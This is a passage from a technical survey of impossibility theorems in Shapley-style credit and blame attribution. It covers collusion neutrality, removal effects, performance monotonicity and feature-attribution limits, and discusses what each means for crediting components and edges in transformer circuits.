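So the dilution under the Myerson value and causal Shapley values isn't specific to their formulas. The proof doesn't cover the flat game, because $X_k$ is its only non-dummy player, so symmetry never applies. But the flat game still fails insertion invariance, because adding a copy at the end of the chain moves all of $X_k$'s credit to the copy.

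If we drop symmetry, the other two properties can hold together, but only if every copying node in any graph gets zero credit. This is because adding such a node changes neither the total nor any other node's credit. Asymmetric Shapley values behave this way if all the sources arrive first. Circuit analysts may not like this result, because an attention head that only moves information from one position to another is nearly a copying node.

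The proof also works for edges if their credits must sum to the total over the whole graph. Sun and colleagues use a telescoping sum to show that DAG-SHAP satisfies this form of efficiency, and they also prove a dummy property. On the chain, any one edge is enough to change the output, but DAG-SHAP gives all the credit to the first edge, so it violates symmetry. Shapley Flow and the recursive value only require the credits on each cut to sum to the total, so every edge in the chain can have a credit of 1. This is probably the better choice for circuits, because a sum over components in series has no clear meaning.

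One could also weaken insertion invariance by letting a new copy share credit with the node it copies, as long as no other node's credit changes. A closely related condition, collusion neutrality, requires that when two players collude and act as one, the sum of their credits stays the same. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no rule satisfies collusion neutrality, efficiency and the dummy axiom together, even without symmetry.

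Three players are enough for a proof if colluding means that neither partner contributes anything unless both are present. The proof uses the unanimity game on players 1 and 2, where player 3 is a dummy and gets zero.

1. If player 3 colludes with player 1, the result is the unanimity game on all three players. So player 1's credit in the old game equals the credit of players 1 and 3 together in the new one.
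2. If player 3 colludes with player 2 instead, the result is the same new game. So player 2's old credit equals the credit of players 2 and 3 together in the new game.
3. The old credits of players 1 and 2 sum to 1. The new credits of all three players also sum to 1, but steps 1 and 2 count player 3 twice, so player 3's new credit must be zero.
4. The same argument gives players 1 and 2 zero in the new game, which violates efficiency.

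Collusion between two players is like redrawing two nodes of a computational graph as one. Dropping the dummy axiom doesn't help much, because van den Brink shows in an earlier version of the paper that efficiency, collusion neutrality and linearity allow only rules that divide the total by fixed weights, whatever the players contribute.

The three conditions are compatible, however, if only connected coalitions can cooperate and the network has no cycles. Hierarchical solutions, for example, choose one player as the root of the tree and give each player what its branch earns, minus what the smaller branches below it earn separately. In the glove market on the line 1–2–3, with player 1 as the root, player 1 gets the whole unit. But this result is of little use for circuits, because the two-route graph is a triangle when we ignore the arrows, and a transformer contains very many such cycles.

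### Credits and removal effects

The second proof shows that efficient credit cannot always equal the effect of removing a route. In the two-route graph, removing either route changes nothing in the OR version and eliminates the whole effect in the AND version. The two removal effects therefore sum to 0 in the OR version and 2 in the AND version, but efficient credits must sum to 1 in both.

Symmetry rules out even the weaker requirement that some formula turn the credits into removal effects. The two routes are interchangeable in both versions, so each gets $1/2$ in both. The formula would therefore have to turn the same pair of credits into an effect of 0 in one version and 1 in the other.

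We can use the decomposition into unanimity games to see what information the credits lose. If $v = \sum_T \alpha_T u_T$, removing player $i$ destroys every piece that needs $i$, so

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} \alpha_T, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad \phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}.$$

The two are equal if only single players have non-zero weights, as in a linear graph. In the AND version, the pair of routes has a weight of 1 and each single route has a weight of 0. In the OR version, each single route has a weight of 1 and the pair has a weight of $-1$.

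One way around this is to report the weights themselves. They sum to the total change, and the effect of removing any set of components is the sum of the weights on all the sets $T$ that overlap with it. This requires $2^n - 1$ numbers instead of $n$. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, and reporting only the weights on single heads and pairs gives exact removal effects only if the larger sets have no weight.

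This proof applies directly to edges, because the two routes are edges into the output. It fails only when components don't interact, as in an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns.

### Better performance, more blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide blame instead of credit. Suppose a group of agents follows policies that give it a lower expected reward than it could have had. Let $\Delta$ be the shortfall, and let $\Delta_S$ be the improvement the agents in $S$ could achieve by changing their policies while the others keep theirs. The paper considers the following properties, among others.

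- Efficiency: the blame sums to $\Delta$.
- Symmetry: two agents who add the same amount to $\Delta_S$ for every $S$ get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent who never adds anything to $\Delta_S$ gets no blame. This is the dummy axiom.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame doesn't rise when it switches to a policy that gives the same or a higher reward, with the other agents' policies fixed.

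No method satisfies all four. The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2 once, with these rewards:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

1. Suppose both choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either agent could remove it alone by switching to 2. Symmetry and efficiency give each agent a blame of 1.
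2. Agent 1 switches to 1, which raises the reward to 0.9 and reduces the shortfall to 1.1.
3. Agent 2 can no longer improve anything, because the reward is 0.9 whatever it chooses. By invariance it gets no blame.
4. Efficiency gives agent 1 the whole 1.1. Its blame has gone up although it did better.

Agent 1's improvement also took away agent 2's chance to prevent the shortfall, so agent 1's share went from half of a large shortfall to all of a smaller one. The argument doesn't use linearity, so dropping that axiom wouldn't remove the impossibility.

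The example also applies to edges if we treat the choices as messages on two edges from independent sources and the table as the output node's function. When both foreground messages are 2 and both background messages are 0, each edge gets 1. Changing only the first edge's background message to 1 makes the second edge a dummy, and the first edge gets 1.1. Shapley Flow and the recursive value both give these credits.

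Performance monotonicity makes less sense for a network, because its purpose is to give agents a reason to improve, and blaming an attention head doesn't give it one. But the theorem still matters when comparing credits across training, because a head may have improved even if its share of the remaining error grew between two checkpoints.

Triantafyllou and colleagues respond with a new method, average participation. An agent is pivotal if it adds something to at least one set. For each set $S$, the method divides $\Delta_S$ equally among the pivotal agents in $S$, then averages each agent's shares over all $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets. In the example, agent 1's blame falls from $\frac13(2 + \frac22) = 1$ to $\frac13(1.1 + 1.1) \approx 0.73$.

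The method satisfies each of the two conflicting properties only in part. The blame sums to the average of $\Delta_S$ over the sets, which is usually less than $\Delta$. The method guarantees performance monotonicity only between policies that leave the same agents pivotal. If we replace 0.9 with 0.4 throughout the table, agent 1's blame rises from 1 to about 1.07.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two simulated environments. In the first, one agent steers an actor across a grid and a second agent can override it for a penalty. The second agent plans with a model of the first agent, so its policy is best when that model is correct. Average participation blamed the second agent least when this model was correct, but the Shapley value did not.

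The second environment has four agents, and the reward depends on at least $m$ of them changing their action. Blaming each agent for what it could have improved alone assigned more than the full shortfall for $m = 1$ and nothing for $m = 2$. Similarly, patching components one at a time into a corrupted run assigns too much credit for OR and none for AND. The Shapley value always assigned the full shortfall. Average participation assigned less as $m$ grew. From the paper's definitions, its total works out at $1$, $1/3$, $2/15$ and $1/15$ of the shortfall for $m = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$.

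This makes it a poor fit for circuits, where many components may all be necessary. If ten components in series each recompute their values, only one of the 1,023 non-empty sets changes the output, so the method would account for less than 0.1% of the change. Another obstacle is that adding a component can lower a network's output. In the agents' game, an agent is pivotal exactly when its Shapley value is positive. This equivalence fails for an XOR of two routes, where both routes are pivotal but have Shapley values of zero.

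### The same credit for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem on what a user can learn from credits about a model's behaviour near a given input. Two practical questions motivate the theorem.

- Recourse: to increase the output, should one raise or lower a given feature? A loan applicant might ask this about a credit score.
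- Spurious features: does the output respond to small changes in a feature that it ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is efficiency measured from the average output over a set of background inputs. Linearity here is weaker than in our list. It requires only that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. The flat Shapley value and integrated gradients have both properties.

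Bilodeau and colleagues treat each question as a statistical test between two kinds of local behaviour, such as increasing and decreasing. The user sees only the credits. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in the class. The theorem states that

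$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin that ignores the model altogether already achieves equality.

The first condition is that the background includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

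The proof uses models that depend on a single feature. For these models, completeness and linearity fix the feature's credit at $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the background. Inside the neighbourhood, only the value at $x$ affects the credit, so one can give the credit any value by changing $f$ outside it.

For example, suppose the foreground value is 0, the background value is 2, and the question concerns inputs between $-1$ and $1$. The first model outputs $t$ for every input $t$ up to 1, then falls in a straight line to $-1$ at $t = 2$. The second outputs $-t$ up to 1 and stays at $-1$ afterwards. Both have $f(0) - f(2) = 1$, so the feature gets a credit of 1 in both. Raising the feature's value slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

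Completeness and linearity are compatible, since the Shapley value has both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) overstates the theorem by summarising it as a contradiction between the two. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every inference from credits is no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also work out an average for the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a background for which the average of $X^n$ lies between $1/2$ and 1, the sign of the credit differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

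They experimented on trained networks, which could be better behaved than the theorem's counterexamples. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each, and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and observed the output.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing. Integrated gradients generally worked less well with a background that set every feature to its average than with one that set every feature to its minimum, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to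 know this in advance.

The result also holds for edges. Suppose the only edge into the output comes from a node whose value goes from 2 to 0, and the output node computes one of the two functions above. Shapley Flow, the recursive value and conductance all give that edge a credit of 1 with either function, so an analyst can't tell from the credit whether slightly increasing the node's value would raise or lower the output.

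But circuit analysts often ask instead what happens if a component returns to its background value. The theorem's first condition fails for this question, because the question is about the background itself. For a model with a single feature and a single background, the credit $f(x) - f(x')$ is exactly the answer. With several interacting components it may not be, but that is due to the conflict between efficiency and removal effects, not this theorem.

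Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input, and the user wants to detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. They construct a test that uses $n$ evaluations at random points, never raises a false alarm, and has a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

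With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations are enough for 92% sensitivity on one feature. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. Activation patching is a direct query of this kind, so circuit researchers already follow the advice when they test a component instead of relying on its score.

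*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proposes giving credit to groups of features. Its own impossibility result is that credits for single features fail even on very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It describes the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, by contrast, as needing complicated functions with many linear pieces and offering no clear way forward. This is a little unfair, since each function in our example has only two pieces, and direct queries are a way forward.

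Group credit suits the AND version of the two-route graph, where the whole unit belongs to the pair. It is similar to reporting the weights $\alpha_T$, but with far fewer numbers. But someone has to choose the groups, and in a transformer the right choice is rarely obvious. We also saw with Shapley Flow that grouping edges differently can change the credit of an edge outside the group.

### Alternatives that nobody used

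The last of the published theorems is about other ways of getting the same result. We saw with random-order values that, according to Doron-Arad and Mossel, credits that can't be negative must ignore such alternatives if they satisfy efficiency and additivity. The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than additivity, which they call submodularity:

$$\phi(\max(v, w)) + \phi(\min(v, w)) \le \phi(v) + \phi(w),$$

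where the maximum and minimum apply to each payoff separately. The idea is that overlapping contributions shouldn't earn extra credit when we consider them together.

The earlier proof used additivity only to discard the alternatives, and submodularity can replace it there. Let $v_r$ be the part of the payoffs $v$ that belongs to the route taken, and $w$ the part that belongs to the alternatives. At most one of them is non-zero for any coalition and route, so their maximum is $v$ and their minimum is zero. As before, everyone's credit in $w$ is zero, so submodularity implies that nobody gets more credit in $v$ than in $v_r$. Since both games have the same total, everyone gets the same credit in both.

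Doron-Arad and Mossel are mainly interested in how this affects incentives. Suppose an engineer can either write some code herself, which creates a value of 0.01, all due to her, or use an existing library, which creates a value of 1, all due to the library's author. The option she doesn't take can't affect her credit, so she gets 0.01 for writing the code and nothing for using the library. She will therefore write the code, which creates only 1% of the possible value, and similar examples can make this percentage as small as we like. So no rule that satisfies efficiency, submodularity and the dummy axiom can always give her an incentive to choose the most valuable option.

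The part about incentives has no obvious counterpart for edges, because a network doesn't choose its computation to earn credit. The independence from alternatives carries over, although one of its assumptions is doubtful because credits in networks can be negative, as we saw with the edge from Suzy's hit to Billy's.

The result fails if we allow negative credits and don't require symmetry. We can take the Shapley value of the route taken and add the difference between two random-order values of an alternative route. This difference always sums to zero and gives nothing to dummies. For example, if the alternative needs both of two players, the Shapley value gives each $1/2$, while a fixed order gives the first 0 and the second 1. The alternative then raises the first player's credit by $1/2$ and lowers the second's by $1/2$, even though it wasn't taken.

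Once symmetry is added to complete the four Shapley axioms, allowing negative credits no longer avoids the result. In each unanimity game that belongs to an alternative, players outside $T$ get zero and players inside $T$ get equal credit. These credits must sum to zero, so they are all zero.

Doron-Arad and Mossel state that their theorem doesn't rule out using counterfactuals to define the game. For example, in the OR version of the two-route graph, a backup route gets $1/2$ because one of the coalitions contains only that route. The theorem does exclude credit that depends on how some other network would have produced the same output. This exclusion should suit a circuit analyst, who wants credit for the steps that this network takes. It is also compatible with implementation invariance, which requires only that the inputs' credits be the same.

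To restore the incentives, Doron-Arad and Mossel drop submodularity and divide the realised value equally among all players who contribute something under at least one route. The engineer then gets half of the value whichever route she takes, so she chooses the library. But if she writes the code herself, the author of the unused library still gets the other half. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this rule to a list of citations, which acknowledges earlier work without weighing it. In a transformer whose 144 heads can all make some difference, the rule would give each head $1/144$ of the value, and the analyst would learn nothing about the circuit.

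### Theorems stated for graphs

None of these published impossibility results is about a computational graph. Two searches of the preprint literature found no impossibility theorem stated directly for credit on the edges of one, though such a theorem may exist. The closest case in this reference is the conflict between the axioms of Shapley Flow and those of the recursive value, which appears on a graph with only a few nodes.

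The searches did turn up a uniqueness theorem. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) considers directed acyclic multigraphs, in which several edges can join the same two nodes. Every node $y$ has a value, and a transform like the decomposition into unanimity games turns these values into synergies $v'(y)$. The credit of a root $r$ is

$$\sum_y \frac{\pi(r, y)}{\pi(y)}\, v'(y),$$

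where the fraction is the share of all directed paths to $y$ that pass through $r$. Three axioms are enough to force this formula on every graph of this kind.

The ordinary Shapley value is the special case of this formula in which the nodes are coalitions, the roots are single players, and each edge adds one player. A fraction $1/|T|$ of the paths to a coalition $T$ start from each of its members, so the formula becomes the sum $\sum_{T \ni i} \alpha_T/|T|$ from the first section.

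The theorem avoids the first conflict in this section by assigning credit only to the roots, so a fixed total never has to be divided among the nodes of a chain. This also limits its use for circuits, because intermediate nodes and edges get no credit.
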